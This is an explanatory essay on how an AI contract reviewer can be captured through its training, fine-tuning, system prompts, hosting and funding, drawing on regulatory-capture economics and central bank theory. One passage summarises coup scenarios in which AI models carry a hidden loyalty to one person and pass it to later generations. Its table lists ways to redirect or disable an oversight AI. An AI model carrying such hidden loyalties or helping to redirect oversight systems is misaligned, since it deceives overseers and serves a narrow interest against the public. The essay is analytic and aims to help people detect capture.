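# How a protective AI system can be captured through its training, updates and operators

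## What a protective AI is and who can redirect it

A protective AI is an AI system whose task is to guard people's rights or check the conduct of institutions. It might screen public contracts for fraud or refuse to carry out an illegal order. Parliaments have long given such work to auditors, courts and independent agencies, but the people these bodies watch can often influence their staffing, funding and rules. Political scientists speak of capture when a body with a public purpose comes to serve a particular person or group instead. An AI system is also vulnerable to capture, because the people who train it, write its rules, run it and pay for it can each change what it does.

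Protective AI systems already in use are few and recent. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of corruption in systems of several AI agents, cites Albania's AI minister Diella, the Brazilian tender-screening tool ALICE and Chinese AI checks on public bidding. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) proposes an "AI Public Decision Auditor" that would work on Diavgeia, a large open collection of Greek government decisions. It would look for irregularities when a public body publishes a decision, and for conflicts with that body's earlier decisions.

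Another line of work puts the safeguard inside every AI agent rather than in a separate inspector. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit their principals, the people or bodies whose interests or instructions the agents are meant to serve. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts that they took the idea from the law of agency. A human agent must still obey the law while working for someone else, so that the principal cannot profit by leaving the lawbreaking to the agent.

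### An invented contract reviewer

Suppose a parliament passes a Public Contracts Act. Under the Act, an AI system called the contract reviewer reads every contract a ministry signs, compares the price with past purchases and checks who owns the supplier. It can suspend a contract for thirty days while an administrative court examines it. A private company, the developer, trained the reviewer. The finance ministry is the operator. It deploys the reviewer, gives it instructions and decides what it may see and do, even though the reviewer also checks the finance ministry's own contracts. A cloud company rents out the servers, and parliament approves the funding each year.

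Although the country is fictional, this division of labour is common. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, public bodies have moved from building AI systems to buying them, and many that lack technical staff see no alternative.

### From training to daily use

The contract reviewer is built on a large language model, a program that turns text into text using billions of numbers called weights. The developer starts with arbitrary weights, feeds the program a vast amount of text, and has software adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting weights are stored in a file. Anyone who can change them can change how the model behaves, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. The earliest way to influence the model is through the choice of text. If the old audit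 files that the ministry hands over contain many frauds by small caterers and none by large builders, the model will probably be better at catching fraud by caterers than by builders.

A model that only predicts words is not yet a reviewer, so the developer writes a specification describing how the model should behave and trains the model toward it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone in the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. In both cases, final authority stays inside the company. Critics writing in Lawfare object that Anthropic's framing overstates the document's legitimacy and understates where power over the model's behaviour lies.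 Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has specialized models that do not fully fit it, so a government that orders a custom contract reviewer should not assume that the published text applies.

OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change, since anyone who wants to alter them must do so explicitly. This is true of the written rules, but OpenAI also concedes that training can lag behind them or teach behaviour that conflicts with them. Unchanged rules are therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

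Much of the teaching happens through preference data. Raters, who may be people or other models, see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. For example, raters might compare two draft findings on a contract that attracted a single bidder, one recommending suspension and the other a note on file. If the raters' guidelines favour the note, thousands of such choices will produce a lenient reviewer without any change to the specification.

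Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, such as the country's own procurement rulings. It changes the weights, as the original training did, so it can remove a behavior as well as add one. The developer and anyone else with a copy of the weights can do it.

The operator then directs the model through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before any user speaks to it. These instructions outrank what users type. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that an operator can change the prompt instantly by editing the text, without retraining the model, and that most providers keep the contents confidential. The developer's rules outrank the operator's but leave the operator a great deal of room. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to obey users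 and operators (which it calls "developers") except in listed categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. An instruction to ignore contracts below a certain value would probably fall into none of those categories. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the promise covers its own products, such as ChatGPT, and not a ministry's deployment.

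A model also needs inputs and a means of acting. An account of AI agents published by the Knight First Amendment Institute likens these to sensors and actuators. The reviewer's sensors are the contract database and the company register, and its actuator is a connection to the payment system. A registrar who withholds ownership records deprives the reviewer of the most important information without changing the model itself.

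The purchase contract can settle some of this in advance, but *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) finds that public buyers largely let suppliers decide how a system should act. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, recommends that cities write forbidden uses into the contract, secure access to logs and documentation for outside auditors, and provide for updates and re-commissioning. These terms also make sense for a contract reviewer, though *Fairness Theatre* reports that technical complexity and restricted access often defeat audit rights that exist on paper.

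The remaining ways to redirect the reviewer have little to do with software. Whoever controls the servers can stop it or load a different model, and whoever funds it can threaten to withdraw the money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) uses the example of Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor millions and had its books signed by that auditor before both firms collapsed: "Whoever pays the checker owns the checker." That is too strong as a general rule, since many auditors continue to criticize the legislatures that fund them, but funding does create pressure. The thirty-day suspension exists only because the Act provides for it, so Parliament can reduce the reviewer's findings to advice without anyone changing the model.

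### Redirection and neutralization

An interested party can use nearly all of these levers either to redirect the system or to neutralize it. Redirection leaves the system running but makes it serve someone else. Neutralization makes it ineffective by replacing it, switching it off, bypassing it or cutting its funds.

| Lever | Who holds it in the example | A redirecting use | A neutralizing use |
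|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer; ministries that supply old files | Leave party donors out of the fraud cases | Supply files too poor to learn from |
| Specification | Developer | Rank ministers' wishes above the Act | Define "irregularity" so that almost nothing qualifies |
| Preference data | Developer, its raters and the author of their guidelines | Reward findings that spare favoured suppliers | Reward findings too vague for a court to use |
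| Fine-tuning | Developer, or anyone with the weights | Train in leniency toward one company | Train the model to approve by default |
| System prompt | Finance ministry | Order harsher review of opposition-run cities | Exempt whole classes of contract |
| Access to records | Ministries and the company registrar | Hide the owners of chosen firms | Cut off the data |
| Hosting | Cloud company and finance ministry | Load an altered copy of the model | Shut down the servers |
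| Budget | Parliament and finance ministry | Tie renewal to friendly findings | Refuse renewal |
| Legal force | Parliament and courts | Make suspensions bind only rival bodies | Turn suspension into advice |

Redirecting a protective AI can be more useful to the person who does it than disabling it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the letter with a warning that later scholars often omitted: it records what one interested lawyer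 expected and does not prove that the Commission went on to serve the railroads. Olney's reasoning also applies to an AI that reviews contracts. If it is redirected, it keeps issuing clean findings that a corrupt supplier can show to journalists, while a reviewer with no power to suspend gives the supplier much less cover.

Capture can also be open or hidden. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an analysis of how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, describes both. In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let it proceed. In another, the head of an AI company tells obedient AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, a hidden disposition to advance one person's interests,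 and each generation passes it on. These scenarios are forecasts, because they assume systems that outperform the best human experts, but the distinction also applies to simpler systems. Opponents can sue or campaign if the finance minister announces that the reviewer will no longer check defence contracts. If someone fine-tunes the model to overlook one arms supplier, opponents have to discover the change before they can challenge it.

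### Telling capture from correction

People who fix a faulty AI contract reviewer use the same training, updates and operator controls that others could use to capture it. Anthropic wants models not to resist oversight because training is imperfect: a model may end up with harmful values or mistaken views, and humans must be able to notice and correct them. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces rules under which a model should not undermine the ability of "legitimate principals" to adjust, retrain or shut it down. The effect of these rules depends on who counts as legitimate. Anthropic adds that it does not mean blind obedience, even to itself, but a model that accepts correction from an authorized official often cannot detect when the official is acting to benefit a friend.

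Governments ask for the same property when they buy AI systems. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes, directs that AI systems for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with the law and with government policies and guidance. Law and policy require the same thing of most systems, but an AI contract reviewer is most useful when the two conflict.

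Carpenter and Moss offer a way to tell the cases apart. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They allow "interest" to replace "industry", which a protective AI requires, since the party that wants it tamed may be a minister. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

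1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it and toward the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest acted intentionally to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

For the first step, Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statute's purpose as the benchmark. This works well unless the interested party controls parliament and rewrites the statute. Carpenter and Moss accept that legislatures can be captured too, though they think deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation by an agency on its own.

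The next example is ambiguous. In its first year, the reviewer suspends 600 contracts, of which the court clears 450 and strikes down 150. Urgent purchases, such as medicines and flood repairs, make up 200 of the suspensions, and the court clears 180 of those and strikes down 20. The finance ministry then adds an instruction to the system prompt not to suspend any contract that the purchasing ministry certifies as urgent. If the next year's contracts resemble the first year's, needless suspensions fall from 450 to 270, but 20 unlawful contracts go through. A road builder with many flood-repair contracts is among those who benefit.

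Perhaps hospitals had complained about late medicines, and the ministry published the draft sentence and tested it on old cases. Or perhaps the road builder's lawyers wrote it, and the minister, whose campaign the firm had funded, had it inserted. The sentence and the figures are the same in both stories. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter in the book he edited with Moss, Carpenter criticizes decades of research on this point. A match between decisions and an industry's wishes may reflect capture, but it may also reflect representation or overlapping interests. Only the third step separates the two stories, and it requires emails, drafts and meeting records rather than statistics. Even those records may not settle whether the sentence reflects capture if the hospitals complained while the builder lobbied.

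The ministry could have let urgent contracts proceed and had the reviewer examine them afterwards, which would have ended the delays and kept most of the protection. Refusing that option without a reason would be a sign of capture, though not proof. A sharp rise in the number of contracts that ministries certify as urgent would be another sign. Software also meets the definition more easily than a human agency does, because a single edit applies to every later contract and is therefore enough to steer the system "repeatedly".

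If the builder did get the sentence added, Carpenter and Moss would probably call this weak capture, in which the public is worse off than it should be but better off than with no regulation. The reviewer would still stop 130 of the 150 unlawful contracts. The remedy would be to delete the sentence and keep the reviewer. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may leave some capture undiagnosed, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. Missed cases seem harder to accept for AI systems. An operator's edits may leave a dated log, which is better evidence than most agencies produce, but a loyalty hidden in the weights may leave no evidence that an outsider can read.

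### Evidence about a rare kind of system

So few protective AI systems exist that nobody can yet measure how often they are captured, and most of the evidence comes from related cases. Economic models show when a watchdog has an incentive to side with those it oversees, if their assumptions hold. Experiments on language models give the most direct evidence of how capture could work. They can establish that a particular change in training or instructions redirects a particular model, but not that any ministry would try it. Changes to deployed chatbots show how owners and governments use their control in practice, though most of these systems don't have a protective role. Reports of watchdogs that lost their funding or powers provide motives and sequences of events, but they overrepresent cases in which concealment failed. Central banks and independent agencies have produced decades of statistics,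 but these all concern institutions with human staff and are open to the doubts about correlation that Carpenter and Moss raise. Attacks on blockchain organizations, where rules run as programs and votes are for sale, show what people do when control has a market price. Security incidents at AI developers can show what access an insider was able to get. Charters and laws establish who formally holds a power, but only a dispute shows whether that power holds in practice.

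## Economic models of how watchdogs come to serve those they watch

Economic models of capture start from what each party stands to gain or lose from a watchdog's decisions, and how much that party would spend to change them. They don't require anyone to be unusually dishonest. This makes them useful for thinking about a protective AI, since the engineers and officials around it respond to money, careers and colleagues as other people do.

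### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries want things only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors, and that politicians supply them in exchange for votes and money. He concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) treats this claim as the founding statement of the theory and pairs it with Mancur Olson's earlier argument that large groups rarely organize when each member has little at stake.

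Suppose a more lenient contract reviewer would let ten builders overcharge the state by a total of 20 million euros a year, and that shoddy work raises the public's total loss to 25 million. Each builder gains 2 million, which pays for many lawyers and lobbyists. If the country has five million taxpayers, each loses five euros a year. A taxpayer who spent a weekend studying the reviewer's rules would get back five euros at most. The builders will probably get the lenient reviewer, although the country loses more than they gain.

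Lobbying on AI is lopsided in the way Stigler would expect. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023, though this measures lobbying effort rather than success.

Dickinson uses Stigler's logic to argue against writing new laws for new technologies. He thinks the largest companies will shape such laws, so courts should rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury. This remedy is weaker for public contracts, because even without a reviewer the ten builders have the same concentrated interest in overcharging and taxpayers have the same weak motive to sue.

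Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) qualified Stigler's argument, which on its own suggests that the industry gets everything it wants. In Peltzman's model, a politician sets a price. Firms give more support as their profits rise, while consumers give less as the price rises. At the price that maximizes profit, a small cut costs the firms almost nothing but still pleases consumers, so a politician who needs both groups sets a lower price.

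The same reasoning applies to leniency. The finance minister chooses a level of leniency, *L*, from 0 to 10. Builders reward it with 10*L* − *L*²/2 units of political support, and voters punish it by withdrawing 4*L*. The minister's net support is 6*L* − *L*²/2, which is highest at *L* = 6. A minister who cared only about builders would choose 10, and one who cared only about voters would choose 0. If a bridge collapses and voters then withdraw twice as much support, 8*L*, the minister's best choice drops to 2.

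But voters can only punish what they notice. If the minister softens the reviewer through a confidential system prompt and voters notice only a quarter of the change, they withdraw *L* instead of 4*L*, and the minister's best choice rises to 9. Peltzman's balancing therefore gives some protection against a public amendment to the Act, but much less against an edit nobody outside the ministry can read.

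### The price of silence

Stigler and Peltzman say little about the difference between the politicians who create a watchdog and the people who do the watching. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole separated them in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature pays a firm for a service without knowing the firm's costs. A supervisor sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which would let the legislature pay less. The supervisor cannot forge this proof but can hide it, so the firm has a reason to buy the supervisor's silence.

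Suppose the supervisor's silence is worth 100 to the firm, so the firm will spend up to 100 on a bribe. Secret payments are wasteful because they involve middlemen, legal risk and favours that cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient. If each 1 that reaches the supervisor costs the firm 1.25, the largest bribe the supervisor can receive is 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80. The reward for honest reporting must therefore be at least 80. More generally, if silence is worth *G* to the firm and delivering 1 costs it *c*, the reward *s* must satisfy *s* ≥ *G*/*c*. Economists call this a collusion constraint.

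The legislature pays the reward only when the supervisor produces proof. If that happens with one contract in ten, the rewards cost an average of 8 per contract, which may be small compared with the overcharges they prevent.

The formula also shows how to lower the required reward. A ban on taking jobs with suppliers might raise *c* to 2, which would cut the required reward to 50. Alternatively, a second auditor could recheck a random quarter of approved contracts and recover any overcharge. Silence would then be worth 75 on average, and the required reward would be 60. Laffont and Tirole emphasize reducing the value of silence. In their model, the legislature does this by offering contracts that leave a low-cost firm with less extra profit, even though the firm then has less reason to cut its costs.

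A bribe in this sense can be anything of value, including a future job. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He co-founded the AI company Mistral after leaving office and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. He was known in office as a critic of the technology industry, so his case is better evidence of how contacts and expertise move into companies than of companies rewarding past leniency.

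### Who can take the bribe when the watchdog is a model

Unlike the supervisor in Laffont and Tirole's model, the AI contract reviewer has no career or bank account, so a supplier cannot win it over with a salary or a board seat. But the engineers who fine-tune the AI, the officials who write its system prompt and the registrar who supplies ownership records do have careers and bank accounts. Any of them can keep it from reporting what a supplier wants hidden, so the collusion constraint applies to them.

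People who can retrain an AI reviewer are also worth more to bribe than an ordinary auditor, because one change reaches every copy of the model. Suppose a supplier has fifty overpriced contracts, and silence on each is worth 100. If fifty human auditors handle one contract each, the supplier must make fifty separate offers of up to 80, and any auditor who refuses can report the attempt. If a single engineer can retrain the reviewer to overlook the supplier, the supplier needs to bribe only that engineer, who could receive up to 4,000 because silence on all fifty contracts is worth 5,000. Few public bodies would pay an engineer that much for reporting a bribe offer.

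Requiring several people to approve each change makes bribery harder. If three engineers must agree and any of them can report the bribe, the supplier has to split the same money three ways, so each can receive at most 1,333. The total is unchanged, but a smaller reward is enough to keep each engineer honest, and the supplier has to risk exposure three times. The benefit disappears if all three work under a manager who can order the change, because the supplier can then bribe the manager instead.

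The developer as a company may also have something to gain. It wants the finance ministry to renew its contract, and the reviewer checks the ministry's own purchases. Nobody has to bribe the developer if its sales staff can guess what would please the ministry.

Some proposals for governing AI would create this relationship deliberately. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of directly supervising a thousand AI companies. The regulators would sell their services to the companies, and the paper concedes that they might help their customers cheat on the government's goals. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let AI companies opt in to certification by competing private bodies in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. He includes safeguards against a race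 to the bottom, which is a danger when companies choose their inspectors.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in such markets, nearly states the collusion constraint in words. If being first to market with a new AI capability is valuable enough, companies may offer regulators more for approval than any government would pay them for vigilance. The study still argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one public regulator. This is plausible for the same reason that three engineers are harder to bribe than one. However, the study did not model capture, and regulators that compete for the same customers might all become lenient together.

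Rewarding honesty creates problems when the watchdog is a language model. Laffont and Tirole assumed that the supervisor cannot forge proof, but a language model can produce a convincing false finding. If the developer earned a bonus for every suspended contract, it could profit by making the reviewer suspicious of everyone. Paying the bonus only for findings that the court upholds would mostly restore Laffont and Tirole's assumption. Someone who wants the truth must also control the bonus, because a finance ministry that gains from silence will not pay for reports about itself. Researchers who have studied human auditors' pay have found that who pays matters as well as how much.

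### Capture through information

A watchdog can come to serve an industry without receiving anything from it. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described one way this happens in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and well-funded companies can submit more technical material than officials or citizens' groups can absorb. The companies' opponents drop out, and officials end up deciding based on what the companies sent.

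Some of this pressure would not affect the contract reviewer, because a language model can process thousands of pages in minutes, though it may miss details in very long documents. But the administrative court has only thirty days to examine a suspended contract, so a supplier can exhaust the judges by answering a two-page finding with 4,000 pages of cost records.

Dependence on industry data would be harder to fix. For example, a country might have only three firms that build bridges, and the reviewer might flag any price more than 20% above the average of past bids. If the three firms have kept their bids high for years, a bridge that should cost 10 million euros might cost about 14 million. The reviewer would then approve a new bid of 15 million because it is only 7% above the average, even though it is 50% above what the bridge should cost. The firms' own bids have set the standard by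 which the reviewer judges them, without anyone bribing an engineer or editing a prompt. Correcting that standard requires cost estimates from someone else, such as foreign engineers or an independent public works office.

Wei and colleagues found a similar dependence in AI policy. Their interviewees described companies withholding information about training data and models while publicizing favourable uses. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. The company that built the contract reviewer would have the same advantage over a parliament that asked whether the reviewer worked.

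In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether information capture appears in public comments on US AI policy. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, and used a language model to extract citations from the remaining 2,664. If businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have contained a lot of it.

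A business comment of average length contained about four citations. Comments of equal length from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. Thirty-eight commenters from several sectors, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

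The study is weaker evidence against Wagner's version of the theory than against another version, because Wagner was concerned about volume. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and left out attached reports, which are an obvious way to overwhelm an official with material. They also measured what commenters sent, not what regulators did with it. Companies can make their case in private meetings, congressional hearings and the press, so a thin public comment may mean only that a company put its effort elsewhere.

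### Capture through shared outlook

James Kwak, another law professor, proposed a subtler explanation in his work on the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators may adopt an industry's views because they see its members as people like themselves, admire them, or move in the same social circles. Kwak called this cultural capture. Such a regulator may sincerely believe that a lenient rule serves the public, so a higher salary or a ban on gifts may not change the decision.

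Wei and colleagues asked about each of Kwak's channels. Status came up in seven of their 17 interviews. One expert described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said that executives dismissed outside critics as old and out of touch. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak thought they had with banks, but one warned that AI auditors attend the same events as the companies they audit.

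Through its training, the contract reviewer can learn the habits of people who go to conferences, even though it doesn't go itself. If the ministry has treated paperwork from a famous builder as reliable and paperwork from an unknown firm as suspect, a model trained on its past decisions may do the same. Among fifty human auditors, one might distrust the famous builder, but fifty copies of the reviewer all have the same blind spot.

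The one advantage of this uniformity is that an independent tester can give the reviewer the same contracts twice, changing only the suppliers' names, and compare the findings. A human auditor would notice the repetition. The test can reveal favouritism toward a known supplier, but it would miss a bias that depends on details the tester didn't vary.

The people who maintain the model are harder to test. The developer's engineers probably speak more often with the ministry's technical staff than with the small firms that lose bids, and may come to see delays as the main problem with the system. They might then measure its success by how quickly it clears contracts. Each update that improved this measure would tend to make the system more lenient, while everyone involved believed it was getting better.

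### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on capture in AI policy. They studied how companies influence the government, not how anyone captures an AI system, but the two are related because a company that sells a protective AI may also lobby over the rules for auditing it.

The team conducted 17 semi-structured interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, mostly from the United States and a few from Europe. The team did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and then said which channels mattered most at the time.

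| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

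The leading channels involve persuasion and access more than payment. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, though another expected them to become important. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that technology investors and executives pledged tens of millions of dollars to political groups promoting industry-friendly policies, so the ranking from early 2024 may already be out of date.

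The interviews also cast doubt on a common use of Stigler in debates about AI, where "regulatory capture" often means that large companies seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought that companies spending a billion dollars to train a model hardly needed a legal barrier as well. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. This suggests that a protective AI may be at greater risk from firms that want its checks relaxed than from firms that want the checks used against competitors, though a dominant supplier might want both.

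These counts don't measure how much influence each channel has. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of channels may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues looked only for harmful corporate influence, mainly in the United States, before the country had any general-purpose AI regulation to enforce. They stress that most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured.

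Birhane and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion after drawing up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looking for them in 100 news articles, 25 collected by experts and 75 from Reuters. They found 249 instances and called on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Disregard for existing laws and self-serving interpretations of them were especially common, a form of influence that had largely gone undetected in the interviews.

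The choice of articles had a large effect on the numbers. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected but in only 3% of those from Reuters. For the movement of officials between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. The labels were also difficult to apply. Two annotators read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which probably removed many mistakes, but another team might still have chosen different labels.

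### Why capture is easier to allege than to show

Carpenter, whose test for capture requires proof of intent, says that scholars and politicians allege capture much more often than they show it. The AI studies illustrate his complaint. Birhane and colleagues count lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it changed a law, and they say their results do not establish causes. Tran and colleagues note that large computational studies have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

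It is also hard to agree on the public interest. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. A rule that advances one of these can look like capture to someone who cares about another. The contract reviewer is easier to judge because its Act gives it a narrow job, but a pattern in its findings can still have an innocent cause. If it approves 98% of a large builder's contracts and 90% of those from small firms, someone may have tampered with it, or the large builder may keep better records.

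Each of the economic models predicts findings that favour the builder, so such findings alone can't show what caused them. The models differ in the other evidence they predict. A bribe should leave evidence of a payment or a job offer, and a change to the AI model that no ordinary fault explains. If the cause is dependence on industry data, the findings should change when an investigator replaces the suppliers' figures with independent ones. A shared outlook should show up in tests that swap the suppliers' names. If none of this evidence appears, better record-keeping becomes the more likely explanation.

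False accusations of capture can also do damage. Wei and colleagues point out that companies sometimes allege capture when it serves their interests, and they cite a study of how such talk helped to legitimize the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. A finance minister who found the contract reviewer inconvenient could likewise claim that the developer had captured it and that the ministry needed to retrain it. Parliament would have good reason to ask for evidence before letting the ministry change the model.

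## Theories of delegation and the power to rewrite a guardian

Parliament can insist on evidence only if the finance ministry needs parliament's permission to change the contract reviewer. In the example it doesn't, because the ministry writes the system prompt and can edit it in an afternoon. A reviewer that is entirely faithful at first could still protect nobody if an official who later wants a different answer can easily change it. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s and 1990s in the case of central banks, which governments set up to resist pressure that those same governments expect to apply.

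### A delegate stricter than its appointer

Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government that wants more jobs therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and break the promise once wages are fixed. Workers come to expect this and ask for higher wages, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

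Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that a society can do better by appointing a central banker who puts more weight on stable prices than society itself does. In a simplified version of his model, the government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

π² + λ(π − πᵉ − *k*)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, and *k* is the surprise inflation needed to raise employment to the government's target. The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the harm from missing the employment target. λ is the weight the government gives to employment relative to inflation.

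Let λ = 0.5 and *k* = 2. Once wages are fixed, the government minimizes its loss by setting inflation at λ(πᵉ + *k*)/(1 + λ), where πᵉ is the inflation people expect. People can work this out, so they expect the rate the government will choose. The expected and chosen rates are equal only at π = λ*k* = 1, where the loss is 1 + 0.5 × 2² = 3. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of only 2, with the same employment.

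If the government hands the decision to a banker whose λ is 0.1, the same calculation gives inflation of 0.2. The government's loss, still measured with its own λ of 0.5, drops to 0.04 + 2 = 2.04. A banker with λ = 0 would do better still here, but this version leaves out the supply shocks in Rogoff's full model, such as a jump in the price of oil. A banker who cared only about inflation would let employment swing too far when a shock hit, so Rogoff's ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

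The finance ministry faces a similar temptation. It wants builders to believe that the reviewer will suspend overpriced contracts, because they will then bid lower. But once the bids are in and an election is near, the minister would rather get the bridge built than wait out a thirty-day suspension. A reviewer stricter than the minister solves this problem if the minister can't change the reviewer.

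### What an override is worth

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) challenged the assumption behind that proviso. He argued that contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the motive for breaking a promise but "merely relocate it". A government that would break its promise about inflation has the same reason to break its promise not to interfere with the central banker.

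The numbers support his claim. Suppose people trust the banker, expect inflation of 0.2 and sign wage agreements accordingly. If the government then overrules the banker, its best inflation rate is 0.5 × 2.2 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.73, which cuts its loss by about 0.43, from 2.04 to about 1.61. It will go ahead if the lost votes, lawsuits or market panic that follow would do it less harm than that. People who foresee this won't expect 0.2. If overruling the banker does the government no harm, inflation returns to 1 and the loss to 3, the same as with no banker.

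| Banker's λ | Inflation if the government leaves the banker alone | Government's loss | Gain from an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the government) | 1.0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.04 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

Overriding a banker is worth more the stricter the banker is, so if the penalty for an override is small, only a lenient guardian can stay in place. With a penalty of 0.2, the banker with λ = 0.3 would keep the job and the stricter one with λ = 0.1 would lose it.

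Even an override cost of 0.43 deters the government only if people start out trusting the banker. If they expect an override and agree wages that assume inflation of 1, a banker who holds firm will cause a slump, and the government would accept a cost of up to about 0.79 to avoid it. When the cost is between 0.43 and 0.79, either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, adds the cost of changing the arrangement to the model. His banker shares the government's λ but is penalized for inflation. The government can soften the penalty later, at a cost that rises with the square of the change and is weighted by φ. Rotondi (2000), in a reply with the same title, restates the result in a form that reduces here to inflation of λ*k*/(1 + φ(1 + λ)²). With the numbers above, inflation falls from 1 to 0.31 when φ = 1 and to 0.1 when φ = 4, but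 no finite φ brings it to zero.

Jensen also found a drawback to costly overrides. A government that cares enough about the future can keep inflation at zero without a banker, because if it broke its promise it would lose the public's trust in the next period. In the example, it must value next year's loss at no less than two thirds of this year's. With delegation and φ = 1, the threshold rises to 87%, because the costly override keeps inflation fairly low even after trust is lost, which weakens the punishment for breaking the promise. Jensen concluded that delegation does not make the best policy more credible and can make it less so.

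Others thought this too pessimistic. Rotondi argues that a fairly high cost is enough if the banker also has a personal reputation for low inflation to protect. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, answer McCallum by pointing to political institutions that make renegotiation slow or unrewarding, and offer the European Central Bank as an example. Rogoff had already argued in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in 1986, that a charter the legislature can revoke is still useful if revoking it takes time. He took seriously the opposing view that a central bank is a "mere veil", which the government would overrule at the first real disagreement. He replied that legislatures are slow, but admitted that nobody would use the right to stall if every legislator agreed to reverse the bank.

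### The cheapest way to change an AI reviewer

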